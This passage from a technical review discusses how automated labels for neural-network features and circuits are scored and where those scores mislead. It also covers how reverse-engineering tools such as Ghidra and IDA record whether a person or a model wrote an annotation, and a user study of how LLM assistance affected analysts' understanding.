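*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turned this criticism into a check on the scores themselves. Its simplest example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

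| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" full marks and precision gives "dog" full marks. Only IoU picks out the right label.

The team then ran the same check on 18 scores. They started with a correct label for each component and removed half the examples that fitted it, which makes the label too narrow. Separately, they added random examples until twice as many fitted, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve passed. Recall, AUC and balanced accuracy often did not fall when the label became too broad.

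Correlation passed when the test examples were a random sample, but failed when half of them were top activations, as in OpenAI's method. Oversampling the top examples makes correlation behave more like recall, which favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues use this to explain the gap that Huang's team found. Tests on generated examples favour labels that are too narrow, so using a generation test together with detection makes sense because each offsets a weakness of the other.

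### Rare features

Balanced accuracy fails on broad labels because most features are rarely active. Suppose that 90% of the texts that activate a feature fit its label (its recall), and so do 5% of the texts that don't (its false-positive rate). If a share *p* of all texts activate the feature, the label's precision is:

```
precision = 0.90 × p / (0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))
```

The table compares a balanced test with 100,000 ordinary texts, of which one in 1,000 activates the feature.

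| | Balanced test | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active texts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Inactive texts | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Active texts that fit the label | 900 | 90 |
| Inactive texts that fit the label | 50 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |

The label and its balanced accuracy, 0.925, are the same in both columns. But in ordinary text, the feature is inactive in 98 of every 100 passages that fit the label. Many features activate even less often. Paulo and colleagues say a typical autoencoder feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts, and at 0.01% the label's precision would be about 0.2%.

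This matters little to someone who sees that the feature is active and wants to know what the text probably contains, since they can rely on the 90%. But anyone who expects the feature to be active whenever a text fits the label, for instance because a safety monitor uses it, will nearly always be wrong.

For at least half of the matching texts to activate the one-in-1,000 feature, the label's false-positive rate would have to be below 0.09%. To establish that with 95% confidence, a tester would have to check about 3,300 inactive texts without finding an error. Common tests are far smaller. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a model judge each label on four active and four inactive passages, then takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates. A label with a 5% false-positive rate would get all four inactive passages right 81% of the time. The paper uses this test to compare averages over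 1,000 features, and it is good enough for that, but it gives little information about any one label. Near misses help when a tester can use only a few passages. For the sports feature, ten passages with company results or election counts would be more informative than ten random ones.

### What current scores are worth

Average scores in recent work look fairly good. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. On Pythia, mean simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text, and mean detection scores (as AUC) from 0.66 to 0.69. GPT-4's simulations from 2023 averaged 0.16 on a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, but the networks, components and test texts differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

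Scores for individual features were much less reliable than the averages. The team repeated the tests, changing one thing at a time, and measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. This share, called the intraclass correlation, is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
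|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples, Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Random draw of examples, Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Wording of the label, Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording of the label, Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

When the examples were redrawn, the ten features that scored best on simulation or detection overlapped with the previous ten about as much as two random selections would. Fuzzing was also sensitive to rewording that didn't change the meaning. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test on several random draws before relying on it, and reporting the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws and the model that wrote the labels. For a single important label, the easiest precaution is to score it on three or four new sets of examples and see how much the scores vary.

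A high score may not depend on the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Language models had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a simple rule that counted marked words and ignored both the label and the text reached 0.969. Active passages had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6. Within each test, every inactive passage had the same number of marks, so the rule could reject those passages once it was given that number.

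The original score could not show whether the language models were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that the marks carried no information, the rule's score fell to 0.499, while a Llama model's score hardly changed, which suggests that the model was not counting them.

Chen's most useful control is to shuffle the labels between features and score them again. On passages cut at random points, a commercial model called Jev had a mean simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels. Chen also recommends publishing the best score a rule can get without reading the label. The study found that the level of a score is weak evidence by itself, but it didn't find that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong.

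### Labels for what a feature does to the output

All these scores concern what activates a component. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote labels based on how a feature affects the network's output, using two methods. The first, which needs less compute, compares the feature's direction with the network's output vocabulary and lists the tokens that the feature raises or lowers most. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a label.

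One feature is active on text about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the network write about war. Neither description is complete, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test such labels, the team generated one set of text with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified. A judge model read the label and tried to pick the matching set, which guessing would get right a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, labels from top-activating passages were right 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the vocabulary method and 54.9% for amplification. Labels from top passages did better than the other two on the generation test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for the vocabulary method and 74.0% for amplification. Giving the labelling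 model all three kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. If there is room for only one label, its author should state whether it describes what activates the component or how the component affects the output.

Paulo and colleagues score an intervention without a multiple-choice question. They measure how much more probable the label becomes, in a language model's estimation, after it reads text that the network wrote with the feature changed:

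```
S = mean log p(label | text with the change)
    − mean log p(label | text without the change)
```

Changing a feature very strongly can make the network repeat one word, which is easy to describe but uninformative, so the test changes every feature with equal strength before comparing them. The test can find features that other tests miss. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the input predicts when it is active, and its detection score was only 0.6.

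Removing a feature is another option, and here the controls matter as much as the main result. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, studied models that answer questions about images. To remove a feature with direction *v*, they subtract the part of each internal state *y* that lies along it:

```
y ← y − (y · v) v
```

Removing a feature for "right side of" from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 30.6 points. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on general questions about images and didn't change on questions about non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "holds". Without those two comparisons, the drop could have meant that the removal damaged the whole model. The 30.6-point drop was the largest among the features listed for that model, and the questions came from the examples that activated the feature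 most, so a typical feature would show a smaller drop. The average for the model's top spatial features was 12.3 points.

### An agent against published explanations

Interpretability agents need a harder test because they can produce explanations of whole mechanisms. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain circuits, which are groups of components that together perform one task. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". According to the published explanation, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the end.

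The team collected six such analyses from earlier papers. The circuits had 8 to 64 heads, and one also included four of the network's other processing layers. Human researchers had sorted each circuit's components into two to seven groups by role. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and 20 example prompts, but not the explanations.

It investigated one component at a time. It could see which earlier tokens a head attended to and which output tokens the head promoted. It could also replace a component's output with that component's output on a different prompt and see how the network's prediction changed. After each round of results, it proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments. For head 9.9, a name mover, it tried sentences with other verbs, such as "Sarah talked to", and sentences with three people. It concluded that the head finds the person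 who isn't acting and promotes that name. It used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component, and 6,382 calls in total. Finally, Claude grouped the components based on their descriptions.

For comparison, a one-pass version of the system prompted Claude for a description straight away, giving it the same tools' results on ten prompts. GPT-5 then judged the descriptions by matching each one to a published description. Both systems came fairly close to the human explanations, but neither matched them consistently, and the agent did about as well as the one-pass version.

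This seems to conflict with the large gains that Han and colleagues reported for SAGE, but SAGE's one-pass baseline received only top-activating passages, whereas this one also received the results of interventions. The kind of evidence may matter more than who chooses the experiments. The scoring was also coarse. For one of the six circuits, the judge had only two descriptions to choose from, so it could easily pick the right one even if that description was vague.

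### Problems with the answer key

Haklay and colleagues looked into the disagreements and found that the published explanations were sometimes wrong. An earlier paper had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so the team checked the head on 150 samples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

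Another circuit, in LLaMA-7B, tracks which object is in which box. Its published explanation lists 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to find the right object and copy it. The team tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most strongly to the right object more than half of the time, and the rate across all 40 ranged from 2% to 90%. The token that head 24.5's output favoured most was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases, so an agent graded against the published explanation would have lost marks for describing that head accurately.

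A second problem was that Claude, when asked, could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published work. A reader of the transcripts could easily have missed Claude's recall, because Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and its descriptions mostly avoided the original paper's terms. For the box circuit, Claude guessed from one example a mechanism broadly similar to the published one, though it didn't recall the paper.

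To see whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the team mixed the real results with scrambled ones:

```
result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result
```

Accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise but fell sharply when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Accuracy may have stayed stable at lower noise because Claude remembered the answer or because it could still see the real pattern.

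Finally, the comparison scores only the conclusion, so a correct guess counts as much as a well-tested finding. The agent had tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, which the one-pass system couldn't do, but this earned it no credit. Anyone using published explanations as an answer key should first check what the model can already recall about them. They should also rerun the original experiments on a sample of the disagreements before counting those disagreements as the agent's errors.

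### Swapping heads instead

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV). The team swaps each set separately on 40 examples and measures the change in the network's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

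```
distance(head 1, head 2) = ½ × (√JSD after KQ swap + √JSD after OV swap)
```

The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts together heads with small distances between them. If *d* is a head's mean distance to the rest of its group and *e* its mean distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is (*e* − *d*) divided by the larger of the two. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the table shows averages for five of the six circuits.

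| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping in all five circuits but usually fell well short of the human researchers. In four of the circuits, groupings with better silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published ones, but there was almost no such relationship in Pythia.

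The test's main limit is that it scores how the heads are grouped but not how the groups are labelled. If the agent put all the name movers together and labelled them "punctuation heads", the score would be just as high. The test also covers only attention heads. Swapping two heads from different layers could make them look unrelated even if they do the same job, because they may receive their information in different forms. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of heads, so even the 18 heads of the GPT-2 Small circuit need more than 12,000 runs. The team calls the method a proof of concept. It is probably most useful for choosing between several runs of the same agent, since their groupings varied a lot.

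### Components with several roles, or none

A component with two unrelated roles makes any single label too narrow. Suppose that 60% of the passages that activate a feature contain sports statistics, 25% contain quantities in recipes, and the remaining 15% have nothing obvious in common. The label "sports statistics" then has a recall of at most 60%. A better report would be:

| Role | Share of active passages | Tested by |
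|---|---|---|
| Statistics in sports reports | 60% | Detection, generation |
| Quantities in recipes | 25% | Detection, generation |
| Unexplained | 15% | |

The short label can be "sports statistics OR recipe quantities". Each role needs its own test, because a strong result for one can hide a weak result for the other. Each role's share should be estimated from passages across the whole range of activations, since the top ones may all belong to one role. Paulo and colleagues warn, however, that a model that sees examples from the whole range may write a label so broad that it means little. Asking for a list of separate roles should reduce that risk.

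A component can have different roles at different positions in a sentence. In the published explanation of the box circuit, head 11.23 appears in three of the four groups, so its label should give the position for each role. When a component's input and output sides differ, as with the "war" feature, the label should describe them in separate fields. A neuron that adds "John" both in text about password cracking and in text about the Gospels has two input roles but one output role.

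If a pattern holds only some of the time, the label can include how often. "Attends most to the previous token in 42% of samples" is longer than "previous token head" but more reliable. The wording should also make clear what would count as a mistake. Huang and colleagues found the vague phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. They also cite labels like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leave it unclear whether question marks are included. If someone has tested question marks and found that the component is not active on them, the label could be "Full stops; not active on question marks".

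Some components will have no label that passes. A low score may mean only that the label is bad, so it is worth trying several, some describing the inputs that activate the component and others describing its effect on the output. If none passes, an accurate entry gives the component's layer and number, the words "no short description found", and the failed labels with their scores. Like the default name `sub_403300` in a disassembler, this entry marks work still to be done.

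## Recording who or what wrote an annotation

A name like `tea_decrypt_block` looks the same whether an analyst worked it out, a model guessed it or a debug file supplied it. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI-generated source code as "virtually impossible to distinguish" from code that people wrote, so the study looked at cases where developers mentioned using AI. A three-word name contains far fewer clues than a page of code. If the tool doesn't store the name's origin along with it, nobody can reliably work out that origin later.

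### Ghidra's source types

Ghidra attaches a source type to every symbol, meaning a name at a particular address. The documentation for Ghidra 12.0 calls this a "prioritized indication" of where the markup came from. An older page, Ghidra's *Enum SourceType*, lists four values, shown here from highest priority to lowest:

| Source type | Who or what supplied the name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `USER_DEFINED` | A person | `checksum8`, typed by an analyst |
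| `IMPORTED` | A file, such as one with debug information | `checksum8`, from the vendor's symbols |
| `ANALYSIS` | One of Ghidra's automatic analyzers | `memcpy`, from a library match |
| `DEFAULT` | Ghidra's placeholder system | `FUN_00401a20` |

Before overwriting a name, Ghidra's code can check whether the new name's source has a higher priority than the old name's source. An analyzer that overwrites only when it does will replace placeholders but keep the names an analyst chose.

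LaurieWired's GhidraMCP stores a model's names as `USER_DEFINED`, which has the highest priority of the four. Suppose a model wrongly renames `FUN_00401a20` to `verify_signature`, and the vendor later supplies debug information with the real name, `checksum8`. The real name is only `IMPORTED`, so an importer that follows the priorities would keep the model's guess. If GhidraMCP had used `ANALYSIS`, the importer would have replaced the guess with the real name.

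The analyst also loses an easy way to spot the model's names. According to Ghidra (2025), hovering over a label in the listing has shown its source type since version 11.4. With this bridge, the model's quick guesses and the names the analyst worked out carefully both appear as the user's.

In February 2026, Ghidra stopped turning special markup in its automatic comments into working links as a security precaution, but normal comments are unaffected (Ghidra, 2026). If a bridge writes a model's text as a normal comment, Ghidra therefore treats it like an analyst's and still turns any special markup in it into links, even if the model copied part of the text from malware.

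### Is there a source type for AI?

Ghidra's change histories for versions 11.4 to 12.1, which cover June 2025 to May 2026, don't mention a fifth source type. Comparisons of Ghidra's programming interface before and after 12.0 and 12.1 also show no change to the list of source types. Version 12.0 changed some code to compare the types' priorities instead of checking for one exact type, which would make a fifth easier to add.

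Release notes can leave things out and later versions may differ, so it is worth checking the installed copy. This short script prints the list:

```python
from ghidra.program.model.symbol import SourceType
for s in SourceType.values():
    print(s)
```

If the list includes a value for AI, the bridge still has to use it. If it doesn't, changing `USER_DEFINED` to `ANALYSIS` in the bridge's rename code is a reasonable stopgap. This advice is an inference from the priority rules. But the change would make the model's guesses look like the output of Ghidra's own analyzers, and an analyzer might replace them. Before version 12.0, a bug let the analyzer that applies data archives replace functions whose source type had the same priority.

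Ghidra also keeps a history of each label, including the account that made each change. But a bridge inside the analyst's copy of Ghidra makes the agent's changes under the analyst's account. Running the agent in a separate headless copy, under an account such as `naming-agent`, should distinguish its changes from the analyst's.

### IDA, Binary Ninja and JEB

IDA distinguishes placeholders (such as `sub_401a20`), names it generates from content (such as `aHello` for the text "Hello") and user names. A script that calls `set_name` can request an automatic name with the flag `SN_AUTO`. Without that flag, the result is normally a user name, so a model's guess again looks like the analyst's work. IDA already has separate flags for functions it recognised from a library signature and functions whose details came from Lumina, so a flag for names from a language model would be a natural addition.

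Binary Ninja gives scripts two calls for naming an address, `define_auto_symbol` and `define_user_symbol`. Neither fits a model's guess well, because the first records the guess as the tool's own finding and the second records it as the analyst's.

None of these categories shows how certain a name is. JEB, another commercial decompiler, can mark code as probably a function, using the value `FUNCTION_MAYBE` listed in PNF Software's *Enum Class SymbolType*. A tool could mark uncertain names the same way and remove the "maybe" once somebody has checked them.

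### Fields on a published feature label

Public labels for neural network features often come with more information than function names do. On Neuronpedia, a label usually shows the model that wrote it, the method that model used and any scores, each with its own method and model. The page's address identifies the network, the autoencoder and the feature number.

Storing the scorer separately from the author is sensible, because one model may write a label and another may test it. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, also separates the two. According to its *Enum Class Assessments.AssessmentSource.SourceType*, the source type belongs to the assessment, so one output can have assessments from several sources.

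Feature labels often don't include the exact passages used to score them, which anyone repeating the test would need. They also often lack the name of a person who has read and agreed with them.

### Six ways to mark a model's work

Analysts who can't wait for better tools have to mark annotations themselves. The table compares six ways to do this in four situations where marks tend to get lost. The entries are inferences from how the tools store data, not the results of an experiment.

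| Method | Someone renames the function | Export to another tool | Merging two databases | A person edits part of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name prefix, such as `VIBE_` | Lost if they retype the whole name | Survives wherever the name does | Survives if that name wins | Stays, but hides the person's part |
| Tag in a comment | Survives, but may now describe the wrong name | Lost if the export has only names | Lost if the other comment replaces it | Can't show who wrote which part |
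| Separate field | Out of date unless software updates it | Lost if the format has no place for it | Needs a rule for conflicts | Works if the field keeps the original text |
| Colour | Survives, but may now be wrong | Usually lost | One colour replaces the other | Can't show it |
| Edit log | Records both names | Left behind unless someone copies it | Someone has to combine two logs | Shows the text before and after |
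| Separate layer of proposals | Leaves the proposal as it was | Only accepted names go across | Keeps both proposals | Keeps the proposal and the final text |

The `VIBE_` prefix is the hardest mark to overlook because it appears in the pseudocode of every caller. It is also easy to remove with the search-and-replace feature added in Ghidra 11.4, which can rename many parts of a program at once. An analyst who strips the prefix before sending a database to a customer also deletes the only record of which names came from a model.

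A tag in a comment doesn't clutter the name, but other software may overwrite the comment, as the cut-down Gepetto script does. Bookmarks avoid this problem in Ghidra. Supported Systems' *Changelog* describes a protocol bridge with tools that create bookmarks of four types (Note, Warning, Error and Info) and list them by type and category. A user could prompt the model to add a Note in the category "AI name" after every rename. Having the bridge's code add the Note would be safer, since a model may stop following an instruction partway through a long job.

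Colour works as a temporary aid for one person, but it can't record a date or a model version, and many analysts already use colours for something else.

A separate layer keeps the model's names out of the analysis database until someone accepts them. This protects the database best, but until then callers still show placeholders. A tool could solve this by showing proposals in the pseudocode in a different style, perhaps grey italics, and by giving them to the model, marked as proposals, when it reads a caller.

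Any record stored outside the text needs care during a merge. Git AI (2026) tracks AI-written lines in ordinary source code, and the prompts behind them, in "authorship notes" alongside the code. Its changelog describes an option for filling in these notes across many past merges. The user rewrites the notes in bulk on one machine, inspects the result and then uploads everything once. Teams that merge analysis databases would need a similar repair step, preferably one that also lets them inspect the result before uploading it.

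A tool should also let users hide the marks without losing the information behind them. ServiceNow's *Tracking AI-generated code* describes a single setting that controls both whether the platform records which code came from AI and whether it shows this. An administrator who turns the setting off only to keep the tracking changes out of update sets, the packages that carry changes between systems, also stops the recording.

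Most teams would probably do best with both a visible mark in the tool, such as a bookmark or prefix, and a fuller record in a separate file. The mark warns the reader, and the record remains if someone removes the mark.

### A minimal provenance record

MAEC, an older standard for sharing malware analysis, offers some precedent for a fuller record. It has five optional fields for the source of an analysis: a person's name, a method, a reference, an organisation and a web address. None of them records whether anyone tested or approved the analysis.

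The record below adds those things. It is a proposal, not a published standard, and its entries are invented. They use the function from the TEA example, `sub_403300`, and the sports statistics feature.

| Field | Function | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Offset 0x3300 in `updater.exe` | Feature 1207 of autoencoder `sae-9b`, layer 9 of `news-classifier` |
| Version hash | SHA-256 of the file: `9f2c…71ae` | SHA-256 of the network: `03bd…c85f`; of the autoencoder: `e6a1…204d` |
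| Text | `tea_decrypt_block` | "Statistics from a sports match" |
| Author and model version | Example-model 2.1, through a protocol bridge, prompt 3 | Example-model 2.1, one-pass labelling, prompt 7 |
| Evidence | Starting value `0xC6EF3720`; fixed key positions; caller passes eight-byte blocks | 20 top passages, saved in `f1207_top.json` |
| Test and score | Emulated on published vectors: TEA block decrypted correctly, XTEA block did not | Detection: balanced accuracy 0.81, 0.87 and 0.90 on three draws; effect on output not tested |
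| Review status | Accepted | Not reviewed |
| Reviewer | R. Okafor | None |
| Date | Written 1 December 2026; reviewed 3 December | Written 2 December 2026 |

The target is an offset from the start of the loaded program because two tools may load the same file at different addresses. If IDA loads `updater.exe` at 0x400000, the function at offset 0x3300 has the address 0x403300. If another tool loads the file at 0x10000000, the same function has the address 0x10003300.

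The hash identifies the exact version that the annotation describes, which is useful when names are copied between versions. Ghidra 12.0, for example, can copy variable names, types and the names of called functions from one function to another in its side-by-side comparison. If an analyst copies `tea_decrypt_block` to next month's `updater.exe`, the hash in the old record won't match the new file. The new record can keep the text, author and evidence, but the test result should be changed to "not run on this version" and the review status to "not reviewed". A feature needs two hashes, one for the network and one for the autoencoder, because its number depends on both.

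The bridge or the host application should fill in the model version. A rename request doesn't have to include it, and asking the model is unreliable because models sometimes give the wrong name or version. If the bridge can't determine the version, the analyst can enter it once at the start of a run.

The evidence field should contain things that another person can check, such as a constant and its meaning. "The code appears to be cryptographic" isn't much use. If the annotated function calls other functions, the field should also list any of their names that the model relied on, so that if a name later turns out to be wrong, people can search for the annotations that depended on it.

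Entering "none" in the test field is better than leaving it empty, because a reader who sees an empty field can't tell whether nobody ran a test or somebody forgot to record one.

The records take little space, about 1.2 MB for 2,000 functions at 600 bytes per record. Most of the effort goes into setting up the bridge to write them, since nobody will fill in 2,000 records by hand.

### Why a single "AI" flag isn't enough

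A flag is much simpler than nine fields, but it combines three separate questions: who wrote the annotation, what supports it, and whether a responsible person has approved it. Take three function names from the same database:

| Name | Author | Evidence | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tea_decrypt_block` | Model | Passed a published test | Yes |
| `hash_block` | Model | None recorded | No |
| `parse_header` | Analyst | None recorded | No |

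An "AI" flag would mark the first two names identically and leave `parse_header` unmarked. A reader might then trust `parse_header` most, although `tea_decrypt_block` has much better support. The analyst may have typed `parse_header` only as a reminder to come back to the function.

Approving an annotation is also different from having evidence that it is correct. Decyx, a Ghidra plugin, shows a model's suggestions in a window for the analyst to review, and accepting one shows that a person chose it but not that they tested it. If the host application approves a suggestion automatically, no person has chosen it, so its status should stay "not reviewed". A name can also pass a test before anyone has looked at it, for example when an agent emulates a function overnight.

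### Names with two authors

Many annotations end up with more than one author. For example, a model might name a function `tea_encrypt_block`, and an analyst who notices that it decrypts might change the name to `tea_decrypt_block`. The `tea` part still comes from the model, and the analyst may never have checked whether the cipher is TEA.

In another field, Loopio, whose software helps companies reuse written answers, shows a simple "AI Composed" mark on any entry where AI has ever helped create or edit the answer. This is cautious, but an answer that a person has completely rewritten gets the same mark as one that no one has edited.

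Endear's *CustomerFieldAiSourceStatus*, from a customer data management system, has three states: AI set the value and it still matches the suggestion, a person set it, or a person changed a value that AI had set. This works better for names. Software can determine the state by comparing the current text with the original suggestion, so the analyst doesn't have to remember to update it. But the state doesn't record how much the person changed or which part they checked.

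Keeping the earlier versions in the record would fix that. This is another proposal, using the same invented names:

```json
{"text": "tea_decrypt_block",
 "history": [
   {"author": "example-model 2.1",
    "text": "tea_encrypt_block",
    "date": "2026-12-01"},
   {"author": "R. Okafor",
    "text": "tea_decrypt_block",
    "date": "2026-12-02",
    "checked": ["decrypt"]}
 ]}
```

The `checked` field shows that Okafor confirmed the direction but not the cipher or the block size. A colleague can see that "tea" is still the model's guess and run the test vectors the next day.

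A change to the text should also reset the test result and the review status, because both apply to the old wording. If someone shortens the feature label "statistics from a sports match" to "sports", its detection score of 0.87 no longer applies. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment is an exception, and the editor could mark it as one.

The author of an annotation isn't always whoever made the edit. If an analyst works out that a function is `checksum8` and tells the model to rename it, the edit log will show the model's tool call, but the author field should name the analyst. If the model tidies up an analyst's comment, the record should list both of them and keep the original comment, since a small change in wording can turn "may be TEA" into "TEA".

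The record should also include names that an analyst has rejected. If the analyst deletes `verify_signature` and restores the placeholder, the database looks as though nobody has studied the function, and the next run may well propose `verify_signature` again. Endear keeps a separate list of fields where someone has cleared an AI-written value. A similar list for functions, with a short reason for each rejection such as "adds bytes; no cryptography", could go into the prompt for the next run.

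## What happens to analysts' understanding when a model writes the notes

An analyst who types a name for a function has usually read the function first. If a model supplies the name, the database contains the same name, but the analyst may not have read the function. A provenance record can show whether the analyst or the model supplied the name. Several experiments now give some idea of whether this affects the analyst's understanding.

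### Forty-eight people and two programs

The most detailed study is *Decompiling the Synergy*, the EURECOM work behind the DAILA plugin. Zion Basque and colleagues recruited 24 self-described experts in reverse engineering, who averaged six years of experience, and 24 self-described novices, who averaged two.

Each participant analysed two small programs in IDA: RPC, a server with its own protocol, and Secrets, an encrypted file manager. Each program has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code. Participants had to explain how an attacker could read a protected file. They had a language model's help with one of the programs, picked at random, and worked on the other without it. The model could summarise or rename a function, rename its variables, identify a known algorithm, look for vulnerabilities, explain a library call or answer free questions. Participants could choose from several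 models, including GPT-4o, the default, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now long out of date. They could not run the programs or use a debugger.

Two researchers graded each written explanation out of 8, with seven points for specific facts, such as recognising the TEA cipher, and one for a fully correct solution. The understanding rate was the score divided by the time taken, in points per minute.

With the model, the novices' average rate roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.07. The paper reports a gain of 98.55%, which is higher than these figures give, though rounding could explain the difference. But another passage gives the novices' unassisted rate as 0.06, which would make the gain much smaller. The experts' rate rose slightly, which could easily be chance. Novices with the model no longer differed significantly from experts.

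Stopping early can also raise the rate. Someone who scores 4 points in 25 minutes and stops has a rate of 0.16 points per minute, higher than the 0.10 of someone who solves the whole challenge in 80 minutes. So a doubled rate doesn't mean the novices understood twice as much.

The experts sent the model almost as many queries as the novices did (728 compared with 789), according to slides from the EURECOM team's conference talk. With its help they spent less time on four functions that contained standard algorithms, such as heapsort and Base64 decoding. The paper gives the saving as up to 2.4 times in one place and at least 248% in another, so its exact size is unclear. They spent more time on two functions with custom logic, and went back to one of these up to 14 more times on average. The team suggests that experts used the time they saved to study the harder code. The model's summaries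 of custom code may also have given them more to check.

### More annotations, but whose?

People ended up with many more names, types and comments when they had the model. The averages for one program were:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 54 | 84 |
| Novices | 41 | 67 |

These are increases of 56% and 63%, though the paper's abstract says "at least 66%".

Among both experts and novices, the people who made more annotations by hand tended to score higher. The number of annotations the model wrote had no significant relationship with the score.

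Bad names don't seem to be the whole explanation. The EURECOM team compared function names with the source code and accepted any name with the same meaning:

| Functions | Model's names correct | People's names correct |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

The paper reports the first difference as statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, which is above its threshold of 0.05 and may be a misprint for 0.04. The second difference was not significant. On this evidence, the model named functions about as well as people did, and better for textbook algorithms if the correct p-value is 0.04.

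Only three sequences of actions involving the model were associated with a higher understanding rate, and each ended with a person making the edit. In the first, which happened 154 times, participants asked for a summary of a function and then renamed the function themselves. In the second, they asked for a summary and then changed a type by hand. In the third, they let the model rename the variables and then named the function by hand.

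The team also compared the ten participants with the highest understanding rates and the ten with the lowest. The top ten sent an average of 1.71 queries per function, half as many as the bottom ten, and nine of them asked all their questions on their first visit to a function. These habits may be a result of understanding and not its cause, because someone who understands a function straight away has no reason to come back with more questions. The groups also differed in experience, with five experts in the top ten and only one in the bottom ten.

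### An invented vulnerability and an unnoticed mistake

Three participants reported a buffer overflow in RPC that didn't exist. In each case the model had suggested it, in a different function, when the participant asked it to look for vulnerabilities. All three spent far longer than average on that function and, according to the EURECOM slides, then submitted a wrong solution early. People who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower.

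According to the slides, these were the only hallucinations detected in 1,517 responses. That is a minimum, because the team found them in the participants' written explanations, where an invented claim that somebody noticed and dropped would not appear. In the survey afterwards, one expert mentioned such a case, in which the model had reported a use-after-free (another kind of memory error) that didn't exist.

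The slides also contain a mistake that isn't included in the count. Their example of a helpful answer shows the pseudocode of `sub_2609` next to the model's summary, which says that the function decrypts a 64-bit block using TEA. But the function chooses its key words with `(v6 >> 11) & 3` and `v6 & 3`, the pattern that distinguishes XTEA from TEA. The paper's description of RPC also calls the cipher TEA.

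Probably nobody lost a point over this, since the solution didn't depend on which of the two ciphers it was. But an analyst who used the summary to write a decryption script would get garbage. This error is also harder to catch than the invented overflow, which people could look for and fail to find, because a summary that matches everyone's expectations gives them no reason to check it.

Overall, errors in the final explanations were no more common with the model than without it. Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, ten written with the model and ten without. EURECOM's web summary of the study attributes false leads in about 20% of sessions to the model's suggestions, which doesn't match this count.

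### Is naming a way of understanding?

The EURECOM team suggests that people learn from naming things. To name a function, an analyst has to commit to a guess about what it does, and a model that supplies the name removes that step. For example, an analyst choosing between `sum_bytes` and `checksum8` for the byte-adding function `sub_401a20` has to look at what its callers do with the total. An analyst who gets `checksum8` from a model can skip this and may never find out that one caller rejects damaged messages.

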